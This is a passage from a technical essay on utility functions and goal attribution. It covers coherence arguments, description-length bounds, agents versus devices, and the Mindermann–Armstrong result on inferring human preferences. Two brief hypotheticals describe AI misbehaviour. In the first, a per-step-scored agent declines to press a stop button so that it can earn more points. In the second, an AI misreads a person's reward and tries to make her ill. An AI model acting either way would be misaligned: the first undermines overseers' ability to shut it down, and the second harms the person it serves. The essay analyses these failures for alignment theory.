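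The bounds of 0 and 1 on the utilities also matter. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) considered an agent whose hypotheses about its environment include every computable function. He showed that, given some further assumptions, if the agent's utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent has nothing to maximize.

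### Scoring single steps

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah scores each step separately. His function U(h, a) is 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximizes the total, and only an agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step.

This works if every history has the same number of steps, but it can fail if the agent's actions affect the history's length. Suppose an agent has at most three steps and can end the history early by pressing a stop button. Its policy is to press the button on the first step and, if it somehow doesn't, to wait for the two remaining steps.

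| Behaviour | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total of the steps | Score for the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button at once | 1 | none | none | 1 | 1 |
| Don't press it, then wait twice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes the total departs from the policy at the first step to earn points for obeying it later. Even if each step counts for only a fixed fraction of the one before, the agent still doesn't press the button when that fraction is above about 0.62.

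One of Leike's co-authors pointed out the problem in a comment on Shah's post. The remedy is to give the agent 0 at every step after it first departs from the policy, so that not pressing the button is worth nothing. Shah replied that he had assumed the agent acts forever, so no history ends early. But if histories are endless, later steps must count for less. Otherwise, an agent that always follows the policy and one that departs from it once both have infinite totals.

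A reward for single steps is even more limited if it can depend only on the current state and action. Reinforcement learning researchers, who train agents with rewards, call this a Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some sets of acceptable behaviours, no Markov reward makes exactly those behaviours preferred.

Suppose an agent spends half its time in each of two rooms and can press button A or button B in either. The acceptable policies are the two that press different buttons in the two rooms. A policy's value is the average of its rewards in the two rooms, and each reward depends only on the room and the button pressed. The two acceptable policies together use each of the four combinations of room and button once, and so do the two unacceptable policies. The two pairs therefore have the same total value, so the acceptable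 policies can't both be better than the unacceptable ones. The cancellation axiom restricted the umbrella programs for the same reason. If acceptable policies only have to be better than the rest, Markov rewards can pick out 14 of the 16 possible sets of policies in this example.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that methods that track earlier steps can express this preference, since the reward only needs to depend on which button the agent pressed in the other room. Miura (2023) instead uses several Markov rewards at once, and proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that they can express every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

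### Random policies and unique solutions

Suppose a walker takes an umbrella on 70% of mornings, chosen at random. The expected utility of this policy is a weighted average of the expected utilities of taking the umbrella and leaving it, so the policy is optimal only if the two options are equally good. But then taking the umbrella on 30% of mornings, or never, is also optimal. A utility function can therefore make a random policy optimal, but not the only optimal one. A program can specify the 70% policy exactly by including the instruction "take the umbrella with probability 0.7".

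In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025; first appeared in 2024), McGregor, timorl and Virgo prove that a policy is the only optimal solution to some control problem if and only if the policy is deterministic. In their control problems, an environment sends the agent observations and sometimes produces a success signal, which the agent may never see. The agent tries to maximize the probability that success occurs at least once.

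The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), constructs a problem of this kind for any deterministic policy. The environment sends random observations and, as long as the agent follows the policy, produces success with probability 3/4 at each step. Once the agent departs from the policy, success can no longer occur. An agent that gets only one chance has a 75% probability of succeeding at least once. The probability rises to 93.75% with two chances and about 98.4% with three. Only an agent that never departs from the policy has a probability of 1.

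Dewey's proof encodes the policy entirely in the utility function, so it works whatever the agent believes. McGregor and colleagues instead give every agent the same goal and encode its policy in the beliefs they attribute to it. Each agent acts as if it believed that a single departure from its policy would permanently ruin its chances of achieving the goal. Restricting the utility function therefore rules out no policies if we can still attribute any beliefs to the agent. Buchak similarly found that we can attribute any probabilities to an agent if outcomes are unrestricted.

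McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for the idea that we could recognize agents by their behaviour. The result holds even though they assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to every sequence of inputs. They doubt that explaining a real agent by such a belief would often, if ever, be useful, and suspect that limits on an agent's abilities will help distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

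Requiring an agent to revise its beliefs sensibly over time also excludes nothing. If a policy is optimal for some problem, after any possible series of actions and observations the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of the problem. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the agent assumes it hasn't succeeded yet. Suppose an agent's first step had a 90% chance of succeeding and leading to a place where action A succeeds, and a 10% chance of failing and leading to a place where action B succeeds. If the agent can't tell which place it is in, it should choose B, because A could only bring a second success, which has no value.

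Limits on memory can make a random policy uniquely optimal. For example, suppose a driver needs the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have passed the first. A driver who always turns off takes the first exit, and one who never turns off misses both. Turning off with probability 1/2 at each exit leads to the second exit 1/4 of the time, which is more often than any other policy without memory. McGregor and colleagues discuss a version of this problem, which philosophers call the absent-minded driver. The utility description picks out a random policy here only because we have also specified what the driver can't remember.

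### Counting behaviours and utility functions

Suppose an agent has two actions, acts three times, and receives one of two observations after each action. It faces one possible situation at the first step, two at the second and four at the third, so it has 7 decision points. With two options at each, there are 2⁷ = 128 behaviours. A full policy also prescribes what to do after actions the agent never takes, which gives 21 decision points and about 2.1 million policies, but each behaviour is then produced by 16,384 different policies.

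A complete history contains three actions and three observations, so 4³ = 64 histories are possible. There are 2⁶⁴ utility functions that assign each history either 0 or 1.

| Steps | Decision points | Behaviours | Complete histories | Zero-one utility functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 256 | about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |

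For strict rankings of six options, only 2.2% of possible choice patterns fitted a utility function. Here all 128 behaviours fit one, so the claim that the agent maximizes some utility function on histories rules out none of them.

The surplus of utility functions also makes it hard to infer an agent's utility function from its behaviour. With three steps, a behaviour can produce 8 histories, one for each sequence of observations. Any zero-one function that gives 1 to all 8 makes the behaviour optimal, whatever it gives to the other 56 histories. For each behaviour there are 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, such functions, including the one that gives 1 to every history. About 1.3 × 10¹⁶ remain if we require that no other behaviour guarantee a utility of 1. An observer who knew the agent's decision at all 7 decision points could predict everything it would do, but would know very little about its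 utility function.

Observers usually see less than this. A single run passes through only 3 of the 7 decision points, which leaves 16 behaviours possible. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that any one history of behaviour fits a utility function that ranks it above every other history. Shah explains why von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't prevent this. Most of the theorem's axioms concern lotteries, so if the agent knows what each action will lead to, the axioms require only a transitive ranking of outcomes. An observer who sees the agent choose one history can always supply such a ranking by putting that history first. Shah uses this to argue that the theorem alone doesn't show that capable AI systems will pursue goals.

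### Two bounds on description length

Listing the 64 utilities takes 64 bits, while listing a behaviour takes 7. For ten steps, the lists take 1,048,576 and 1,023 bits. But a short program might generate either list, so it is fairer to compare the shortest programs that do so. Let K(x), the description length of x, be the length of the shortest program that outputs x.

The first bound applies to the action-matching function Uπ for a computable policy π:

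K(Uπ) ≤ K(π) + c₁

To compute Uπ, we can run the program for π on each part of the history in turn. The utility is 1 if its output always matches the recorded action, and 0 otherwise. The extra instructions are the same for every policy, so their length, c₁, is constant.

The second bound runs in the other direction. Let M be the agent's prior, which gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. If a planner uses U and M to choose the actions in π, then:

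K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(M) + K(planner) + c₂

A program for π can contain the other three and run the planner. In the three-step example, the planner starts with the 16 histories that can precede the last action. For each history, it averages the utilities each action might lead to, selects the action with the higher average and stores that average. It then repeats this for the 4 histories that can precede the second action, and then for the first action.

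This method requires a finite number of steps, since an endless history has no last action to start from. Endless histories also prevent a program from computing Uπ, because it could find an action that doesn't match π but could never confirm that all of them do, just as no program could confirm that Demski's agent never presses its button. We can avoid this by giving a history a utility of 1 − 1/2ⁿ if the agent follows π for exactly n steps before departing from it, and 1 if it never departs. A program can calculate this utility to any accuracy by reading enough of the history, and π is still optimal.

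The planner also needs a rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first action on its list when two are equally good. If U assigns 1 to every history, all policies are optimal, including ones with very long descriptions. U itself has a very short description, so the second bound can't hold for all of them. It holds for the policy the planner selects with its tie-breaking rule.

Finally, the planner must be able to finish its calculations. It can compare expected utilities exactly if all the probabilities and utilities are rational numbers. If the prior or the utility function is uncomputable, no program can contain it, and the bound is not useful.

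Suppose we fix one planner and one prior that gives every observation a nonzero probability. Together, the bounds imply that the shortest utility function that leads this planner to a behaviour and the shortest program for that behaviour differ in description length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the behaviour. This constant could be large, because a prior for the real world might be very long. It is also constant only if we use the same prior for every agent.

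The bounds don't account for running time. Our planner examines over a million histories for ten steps, whereas a program that reacts directly to its last observation might need almost no calculation. Physical limits rule out most behaviours. With two possible observations, a table of responses for 270 steps would have about 10⁸¹ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so an agent that runs for that long needs a much shorter program. But by the first bound, any such program has a corresponding utility function that is almost as short, so this limit doesn't favour either kind of description.

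### Tyler's dispute with his critics

In 2010 and 2011, Tyler argued on the forum LessWrong that utility functions are universal. He held that a utility function written in a general-purpose programming language can represent any pattern of responses a computer can produce, so it can describe robot vacuum cleaners and thermostats as well as people.

One critic offered a counterexample. A program chooses A from A and B, B from B and C, and C from C and A, and someone resets it before every choice. These choices form a cycle, so they fit no utility function on the three options. Tyler replied with a utility function whose outcomes include what the program remembers being offered:

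| Remembered menu | Choice | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 1 |
| A and B | B | 0 |
| B and C | B | 1 |
| B and C | C | 0 |
| C and A | C | 1 |
| C and A | A | 0 |
| Any menu | Any other action | 0 |

This is the action-matching function for histories with one menu and one choice. It also labels each option with its alternative, as in the redescription of Herb's shares. A critic answered that the discussion would have been clearer if Tyler had said from the start that he disagreed about the domain. Tyler accepted one limit on his claim, that no computable function can represent uncomputable preferences.

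Another critic objected that if every set of actions maximizes utility, no action is irrational and decision theory is useless. Tyler replied that this was like calling a universal computer useless to scientists because it can be programmed to predict anything. The comparison supports both sides. Scientists need a computer that can run any theory, but they learn nothing about the planets from the fact that a theory of planetary motion runs on it. Similarly, a particular utility function can predict an agent's actions even if the claim that the agent has some utility function predicts nothing.

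Tyler also argued that a utility-based model need not be much longer than the shortest model of the agent's actions. We can take any such model, assign 1 to the action it predicts and 0 to every other action, and select the action with the highest utility. This is the reasoning behind the first bound. A critic compared the argument to praising a new file format because its files are only a few bytes larger than an existing format's, even though they contain the same information and have no other advantage. The second bound strengthens this objection by showing that, for a fixed planner and prior, utility functions can't be much shorter than programs either.

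One critic suggested that a human utility function might be no simpler than a human brain, since this construction contains a copy of the agent. Tyler answered that the brain might contain a lot of useless noise. He was right that a utility function could be simpler than the brain, because it can leave out anything that never affects behaviour. But the bounds imply that it can't be much simpler than the shortest program that behaves like the person, unless the planner or the prior contains the missing detail.

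The most basic objection was that the utilities in Dewey's proof don't affect what his machine does. The machine calculates what the original agent would do, labels that action with a utility of 1, and performs it. It would do the same without the label. The critic compared this to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Tyler replied that without the label the machine wouldn't be a utility maximizer, so the proof needs it.

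They were defending different claims. Dewey's proof shows that a suitable utility function exists, regardless of how it was found. It doesn't show that the agent chooses by comparing utilities. A general planner given the action-matching function would compare them, but to evaluate each action it would have to run the original agent's program and check whether the action matched.

Critics repeatedly asked Tyler for a thermostat's utility function that wasn't trivial in this way, and he didn't produce one. He replied that separating an agent's utility function from its beliefs shows which part of the agent is fixed and which part responds to the environment. One critic then explained that describing an agent this way might help with people, who can do a huge variety of things, because knowing what result someone wants narrows their likely actions to the few that would bring it about. A thermostat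 can do so few things that a list of its responses already covers them all.

### What a goal adds

Suppose an agent on a 10-by-10 grid can move up, down, left or right. A table with one move for each of the 100 squares takes 200 bits, because each move takes 2. If the agent is heading for a particular square, specifying that goal takes about 7 bits, because there are 100 candidates. A fixed planner can then find the shortest route from any square, moving horizontally first when several routes are equally short. At the goal itself, where the move doesn't matter, the planner outputs "up".

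Only 100 of the about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible tables fit this account, so an observer can use it to predict a lot from very few observations. Suppose we see the agent move right from column 3, row 5, and down from column 8, row 5, counting columns from the left and rows from the bottom. The goal must be in column 8, below row 5. The 4 remaining candidates all lead to the same move on 95 of the 98 squares where we haven't seen the agent. If any table were possible, we could infer nothing from the two observations about the other 98 squares.

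These predictions come from assuming that the agent wants to reach a single square and breaks ties in a known way. Assuming only that the agent maximizes utility wouldn't yield them, because every one of the 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ tables has a utility function that ranks the table's actions highest. For a table with no pattern, describing that function takes about 200 bits plus the fixed instructions for comparing moves.

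We can also get this saving without describing the agent in terms of goals. If the goal is in column 8, row 3, a program could move the agent horizontally to column 8, then vertically to row 3. This program also needs about 7 bits to specify the square, and its fixed instructions may be shorter than the planner's. It produces the same moves without assigning a utility to anything. A slightly longer program could contain the planner and the goal square. Describing the agent by its goal therefore takes far fewer bits than a table of moves but has no advantage over the best program, as we would expect from the two bounds.

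The descriptions imply different behavior if we change the grid. Suppose the agent starts in column 3, row 2. In the open grid, it reaches the goal in 6 moves. Now we put a wall between columns 5 and 6, with a gap only in the top row. An agent that uses the table or the simple rule walks to column 5 and then pushes against the wall forever. An agent with a planner and a map showing the wall goes up to the gap and down the other side, and reaches the goal in 20 moves. If we construct an action-matching function from the original table and give it to a planner, the agent will push against the wall, because that move matches the table.

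We could extend the table to cover grids with walls. There are 180 places for a wall between neighbouring squares, which gives 2¹⁸⁰ possible layouts, and a table covering them all would take about 3 × 10⁵⁶ bits. The goal still takes 7 bits, though the planner must now be able to search for a way around the walls. A program that contains the same search is again just as short. So the goal adds only the hypothesis that one part of the program specifies the square, another part finds the route, and the first part stays the same when the walls move. This is close to what Tyler said about separating the fixed part of an agent from the rest. Someone who has seen the agent only in the open grid can use the hypothesis to predict what it will do in a grid with walls.

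Leike and colleagues rely on a similar separation in training. They argue that learning a reward function separately from the policy disentangles the agent's objective from its behaviour, so developers can later use a more capable agent with the same reward. In the grid, a better planner would find routes that a weaker one had missed. With the action-matching function, however, even a better planner could at best copy the original policy, including all its mistakes.

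Testing the agent with a wall also requires knowing something about its beliefs. If it pushes against the wall, it may lack a planner or have a planner with an outdated map. If we make sure it has seen the wall and it still doesn't go round, we can reject the hypothesis that it is planning a route to that square. But we can't reject the hypothesis that it maximizes some utility function, because it might want to move right as many times as possible, or believe that leaving its row would be disastrous. The observer in McGregor and colleagues' theorem already knows how the system would respond to every possible input, including every possible wall.

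## Whether a preference for simple utility functions restores content

The hypothesis that an agent maximizes some utility function survives every test because we can always supply a function that copies the agent's policy. We could give such functions very little weight and attribute a goal to a system only when a simple utility function explains its behaviour well. This fits the way people talk about goals. As *Goals and short descriptions* points out, saying that an agent's goal is to exit mazes is a short description of what it does. The same description works in a larger maze.

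### Bayes' rule for goals

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, a lightly revised version of a 2015 article, turns this idea into a formula. Preference utilitarians want to satisfy everyone's preferences, and Oesterheld asks how they could do so in a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that change state according to a fixed rule. Nothing in such a world comes labelled as an agent, so we have to work out from each pattern of cells what it wants, if anything. By Bayes' rule:

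P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Here s is the system, u is a utility function, and P(u) is a simplicity prior. P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational designer who wanted to maximize u would have chosen s. P(s) is the same for every u, so it doesn't affect how utility functions compare.

The likelihood and the prior in the numerator both limit the goals we can attribute. Almost any object increases entropy, so a designer who wanted more entropy was unlikely to choose this object in particular. Contrived utility functions may make s very likely, but they have long descriptions and so a low prior.

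Suppose we know what the three-action agent, with its 128 possible behaviours, would do at all 7 decision points. A constant utility function makes every behaviour equally good, so it gives the actual one a probability of 1/128. The action-matching function gives it a probability of 1, but if the behaviour has no pattern, specifying it takes 7 bits, which divides the function's prior by 128 and cancels the gain. If the fixed instructions for matching actions take another 5 bits, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the constant function, under which the agent wants nothing. A utility function beats the constant one only if it predicts more bits of behaviour than it adds to the description.

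However, some action-matching functions pass this test easily. If the agent always takes the first action on its list, a few bits specify the whole behaviour. Over ten steps, the function predicts 1,023 bits, so we would conclude that the agent wants to keep taking the first action. Many people would hesitate to call this a goal, because the agent does nothing to make sure it can carry on. So a short description isn't enough for having a goal in the everyday sense.

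Oesterheld accepts that the prior is subjective and that a physical system has no "true intentions" beyond its structure. He introduces the designer to give P(s | u) a meaning. To calculate it, we also have to say what an approximately rational designer would choose, which brings back the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. We can therefore use Bayes' rule to identify a goal only after specifying a planner.

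### Agents and devices

There are also explanations that don't mention goals, and a simplicity prior favours a goal over them only if the goal and its planner together take fewer bits to describe. For the earlier agent that heads for one square on a 10-by-10 grid, suppose the planner takes 150 bits, including a map of the grid. The goal adds about 7, for a total of 157, while a table with a move for each square takes 200. The odds are then 2⁴³ to 1, or about 9 trillion to 1, in favour of the goal. On a 3-by-3 grid, the planner and goal take about 153 bits and the table takes 18, so the odds are about 4 × 10⁴⁰ to 1 in favour of the table. As the grid grows, 9 by 9 is the first size at which the planner and goal take fewer bits than the table.

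These odds assume we have seen the agent's move on every square. If every table is equally likely, each new move has probability 1/4, so the table hypothesis loses 2 bits for every new square we observe. On the 10-by-10 grid, we need to see the right move on 79 squares before the goal becomes the better explanation. If we don't count the planner's 150 bits, 4 squares are enough.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This is a poor way to predict a falling stone, because we would have to explain why a stone that wants to reach the ground follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it keeps the room near the set temperature" is about as simple as "it starts heating when the room is too cold". For the Go program AlphaGo,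 "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than the huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers that make up the neural network that chooses its moves.

Orseau and colleagues give the two kinds of explanation equal prior probability. A device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent is a utility function that a planner maximizes. Let M_d be the probability that the device hypotheses give to the observed actions, averaged according to their priors, and let M_g be the corresponding average for agents. Then:

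P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on its last one and what is in front of it. This gives 24 possible situations with 4 moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and sometimes makes a wrong move. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower score means a better explanation. I calculated the odds from the differences between scores.

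| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, about 290 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device, about 110 billion to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

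The paper's stated result for the wall-follower implies odds of only about 30 million to 1, which doesn't match the paper's scores, but both favor the device hypothesis. The inefficient route to the balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route because it is longer and the balloon is hard to reach, so a device is unlikely to get there by accident. On the random walk, both hypotheses do slightly worse than assigning each move a probability of 1/4, which would score 138.6.

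In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. Agents with a single fixed goal scored 92.1 and devices scored 64.5, so the odds were about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device. When Orseau and colleagues let agents change their goals occasionally, the agent score improved to 30.3, and the odds became about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent. The behaviour was the same in both calculations, so the result depends heavily on which agents and devices we compare, as the paper's subtitle, *A Relative Definition of Agency*, suggests.

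### When devices include every program

The devices in these experiments couldn't plan. If we allow any program to be a device, some devices contain the planner and a utility function, and they do exactly what the corresponding agents do. If the planner takes c bits, each agent has a matching device whose description is at most c bits longer than the agent's utility function, ignoring the few bits needed to join the parts. Hence:

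M_d ≥ M_g / 2ᶜ

The odds in favour of an agent can therefore never exceed 2ᶜ to 1, however long we watch. With a 150-bit planner, this ceiling is about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ to 1. It is so high only because we did not count the planner's 150 bits for agents. If we count them for agents too, the ceiling falls to about 1 to 1, and the goal hypothesis's 43-bit advantage over the table does not favour an agent, because another device is about as short as the goal hypothesis.

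The odds have a similar bound in the other direction. If we allow every utility function, each deterministic device has a utility function that matches its actions and is only slightly longer than its program. The odds then stay between two constants whatever the system does, as we would expect from the description-length bounds in the previous section. A comparison between agents and devices has content only if we leave something out of one class or treat the classes differently.

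Orseau and colleagues suggest using the speed prior, which counts a program's computation time as well as its length. Suppose each doubling of the running time adds one bit. A 20-bit program that takes about a million steps then counts as 40 bits, because a million is about 2²⁰. If the planner's running time isn't counted for agents, this creates the opposite problem. A 25-bit action-matching function describes the same behaviour, so a slow device looks like an agent. Orseau and colleagues propose counting the bits of utility functions twice, which raises this one to 50 bits and gives the device description the lower total. This makes the mistake rarer, but a 20-bit program that takes a trillion steps counts as about 60 bits, so it still looks like an agent.

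Kosoy has proposed a definition that charges policies for their computation too. An agent has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if we can find a utility function U and a prior such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as the agent's satisfies:

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D + g

C measures a program's complexity by combining its description length, the memory it needs and the logarithm of its running time. It also counts the time and memory needed to produce the program. D measures how far the agent's prior is from a simplicity prior. An action-matching function is about as complex as the policy it copies, so its g is about 0. A high g requires a goal that is easy to state and check but hard to achieve.

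On the open grid, the rule "move horizontally, then vertically" reaches the goal as quickly as the planner, so g is low even if the agent plans. g could be higher in a maze where no simple rule works. Kosoy's definition thus measures how hard it is to match the agent's achievement, not whether the agent contains a representation of its goal. Kosoy also conjectured that agents with a high enough g have nearly definite goals, but later thought that the first formal version was false.

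### The choice of programming language

All these lengths depend on the programming language. Suppose a language has a built-in command for finding the shortest route, so that the planner takes 10 bits instead of 150. On the 3-by-3 grid, the goal hypothesis then takes about 13 bits and the table takes 18. An observer using this language would therefore attribute a goal to the agent, even though the table of moves was the shorter hypothesis in the earlier language.

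Any two general-purpose languages assign lengths that differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other. Evidence can overcome this constant if the hypotheses make different predictions. On the 10-by-10 grid, the built-in command reduces the number of squares we need to observe from 79 to 9. The 3-by-3 grid has only 9 squares, which are too few to make up for the goal's longer description in the original language.

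If two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, no evidence can correct the language's bias towards one of them. For example, when we compare a goal with a program that contains the same goal and planner, which is shorter depends on the language. We could try to use only reasonable languages, but researchers haven't agreed on what makes a language reasonable. This is a minor problem if we only want to predict the agent's behaviour, since both hypotheses give the same predictions, but it matters much more if we want to give the agent what it wants.

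### Separating goals from mistakes

People make systematic mistakes, so an AI that learned our goals by watching us would have to distinguish our mistakes from our goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong prove that it can't do this from behaviour alone, and argue that a simplicity prior doesn't help.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives each action in each state a value between −1 and 1. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's biases. A pair is compatible with the person's actual policy π when p(R) = π. An observer who knows π and how the environment works can predict everything the person will do. But every reward function belongs to some compatible pair,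 because the planner might ignore its input and always output π.

Suppose a woman exercises every morning and eats a large cake every evening. We would probably say that she wants to be healthy but can't resist cake. Other pairs fit her behaviour equally well:

| Pair | How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Usually does what is best for her, but gives in to cake | Health |
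| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what she does |
| Negated greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid everything she does |
| Indifferent | Follows the same routine whatever the reward | Nothing |
| Negated sensible | Does what the sensible planner would do for someone with the opposite desires | Illness |

The middle three pairs are degenerate. In the greedy pair, the reward is the action-matching function for single steps. The next pair reverses both the reward and the planner, so the two changes cancel. In the indifferent pair, the reward is 0 everywhere and the planner contains the whole policy.

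These degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Suppose that pair, whatever it is, takes 1,000 bits. A program can run its planner on its reward function to get the policy, then use the policy to build any of the degenerate pairs. If the extra instructions take at most 20 bits, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,020 bits. Mindermann and Armstrong call a language c-reasonable if these operations never add more than c bits. They concede that the result fails in some contrived languages, such as one in which the symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair has an enormous description.

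If the sensible pair is the simplest, a simplicity prior can favour it over a given degenerate pair by at most about a million to 1 (2²⁰ to 1), and no observation will increase these odds. If the sensible pair takes 1,100 bits, each degenerate pair is at least 2⁸⁰ times as probable as it is.

The negated sensible pair creates a more serious problem. Reversing a pair takes only a short instruction, and reversing it again restores the original, so the two descriptions differ in length by at most c bits, and a small change to the language could change which is shorter. Suppose these are the only two pairs under consideration. If the sensible pair is shorter by one bit, it has a probability of 2/3, and an AI that maximizes the woman's expected reward will promote her health, because 2/3 × R + 1/3 × (−R) = R/3. If the negated pair is shorter by one bit, the expected reward is −R/3, and the AI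 will try to make her ill.

### What high regret means

A mistake about someone's reward function might not matter much if the AI could choose a policy that was fairly good under all of them. Regret measures how far a policy falls short. It is the difference between what the best possible policy would earn on the true reward function and what the chosen policy earns:

Regret(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

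V(π, R) is the expected total reward from following π, and V*(R) is the highest expected total that any policy can achieve. Suppose an AI must press one of two buttons without knowing which has a reward of 1 and which has a reward of −1. If it presses the wrong button, its regret is 2, the largest possible. It can limit its expected regret to 1 by tossing a fair coin, but it can't guarantee anything lower.

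Mindermann and Armstrong use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that extends this to every environment of the kind they consider. Whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible. This is because a policy with a high total reward under R has a low one under −R. Its regrets under the two add up to the gap between the best and worst possible totals under R, so at least one is half that gap or more. So an AI that knows everything about a person's behaviour, but nothing about how the person plans, can't rule out doing badly by the person's own standards.

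Economists and engineers already knew of milder ambiguities, such as the choice of unit. Different reward functions can also make the same policy optimal in one environment, but if the agent always acts optimally, we can tell them apart by watching it in enough other environments. The wall on the grid was such a test. These tests don't work if we know nothing about the planner, because a person's behaviour across all environments is just a larger policy, and the same five pairs fit it.

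### Whether the sensible pair is more complex

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the degenerate pairs are nearly the simplest. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex, and offer three arguments. First, human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a sensible pair would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about rationality vary. People disagree about whether Allais's choices are mistakes, and some change their minds after hearing an argument, so choosing one sensible pair requires information that the policy doesn't contain. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's goals from their behaviour, without success.

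A critic replied that these arguments show the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the alternatives. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might combine the person's goals with their biases. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because we would construct them from it. A pair can also contain more information than the policy without being longer. On the 10-by-10 grid, the pair takes 157 bits and determines the whole 200-bit table, even though it also includes the goal, which is not in the table.

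The critic also compared the problem to physics, where we explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. Degenerate explanations exist there too. The initial conditions could list every event in history, and the laws could only reproduce the list. If the existence of such explanations meant that simplicity can't identify a person's goals, it would also mean that simplicity can't identify the laws of nature, yet physicists rely on simplicity successfully.

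The comparison weakens the conjecture but doesn't solve the problem of the negated pair. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* explains the difference by distinguishing two reasons for attributing goals. Dennett attributes them to predict behaviour, while Armstrong wants to know what people prefer so that an AI can satisfy their preferences. The sensible pair and its negation predict behaviour equally well, so either serves Dennett's purpose, but Armstrong needs to know which is right. Another critic found the whole result unsurprising, arguing that people aren't reward maximizers with a few biases, and that there is no objectively best way to fit them to a model that doesn't describe them.

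Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that we need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation can't provide. People must share some already, since they often agree about each other's mistakes. One common assumption is noisy rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely. This accounts for random mistakes but not systematic ones, so we would infer that the woman values the evening cake. Owain Evans and colleagues instead modelled particular biases, such as impatience, and inferred them together with the preferences. This requires knowing in advance which biases to look for.

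Assumptions about the planner exclude the indifferent pair and both negated ones, but not the greedy pair, because the woman does act optimally if she wants to do exactly what she does. To exclude this pair using a single environment, we also have to restrict the reward function, for instance by requiring it to depend on her health and not on her actions.

### Measuring goal-directedness without a simplicity prior

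MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, restrict the utility function in this way. They ask how much better a utility function predicts an agent's decisions than random guessing does, and they let the investigator choose which variables the function may depend on. For a policy π and a utility function U, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is:

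MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E[Σ (log π′(d) − log(1/n))]

The sum covers all the agent's decisions. For each decision, d is the option the agent takes, n is the number of options available, and π′(d) is the probability that a model policy π′ gives to d in the agent's situation. E is the average over what happens when the agent follows π. There is one model policy for every level of expected utility the agent could reach, from the worst to the best. Each is the most random policy that reaches its level, so it adds no assumptions about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, a model policy chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures competence.

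Suppose a mouse smells cheese on one side and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The best model policy has β = log 2 and moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random has a MEG of 0, as does any agent that can't affect the variables in the utility function.

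A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has a MEG of 0.69, because β can be negative. A utility function and its opposite therefore get the same MEG. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could make the measure negative for agents that do worse than random. But this would mean assuming that agents are better than random at getting what they want, which is the kind of normative assumption Mindermann and Armstrong say we need.

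If we don't know the utility function, we can take the highest MEG of any function on the chosen variables. MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG for both known and unknown utility functions on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to get from one end of the top row to the other without falling off the cliff between them, while wind sometimes blows it upwards. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated MEG for the optimal policy at each size.

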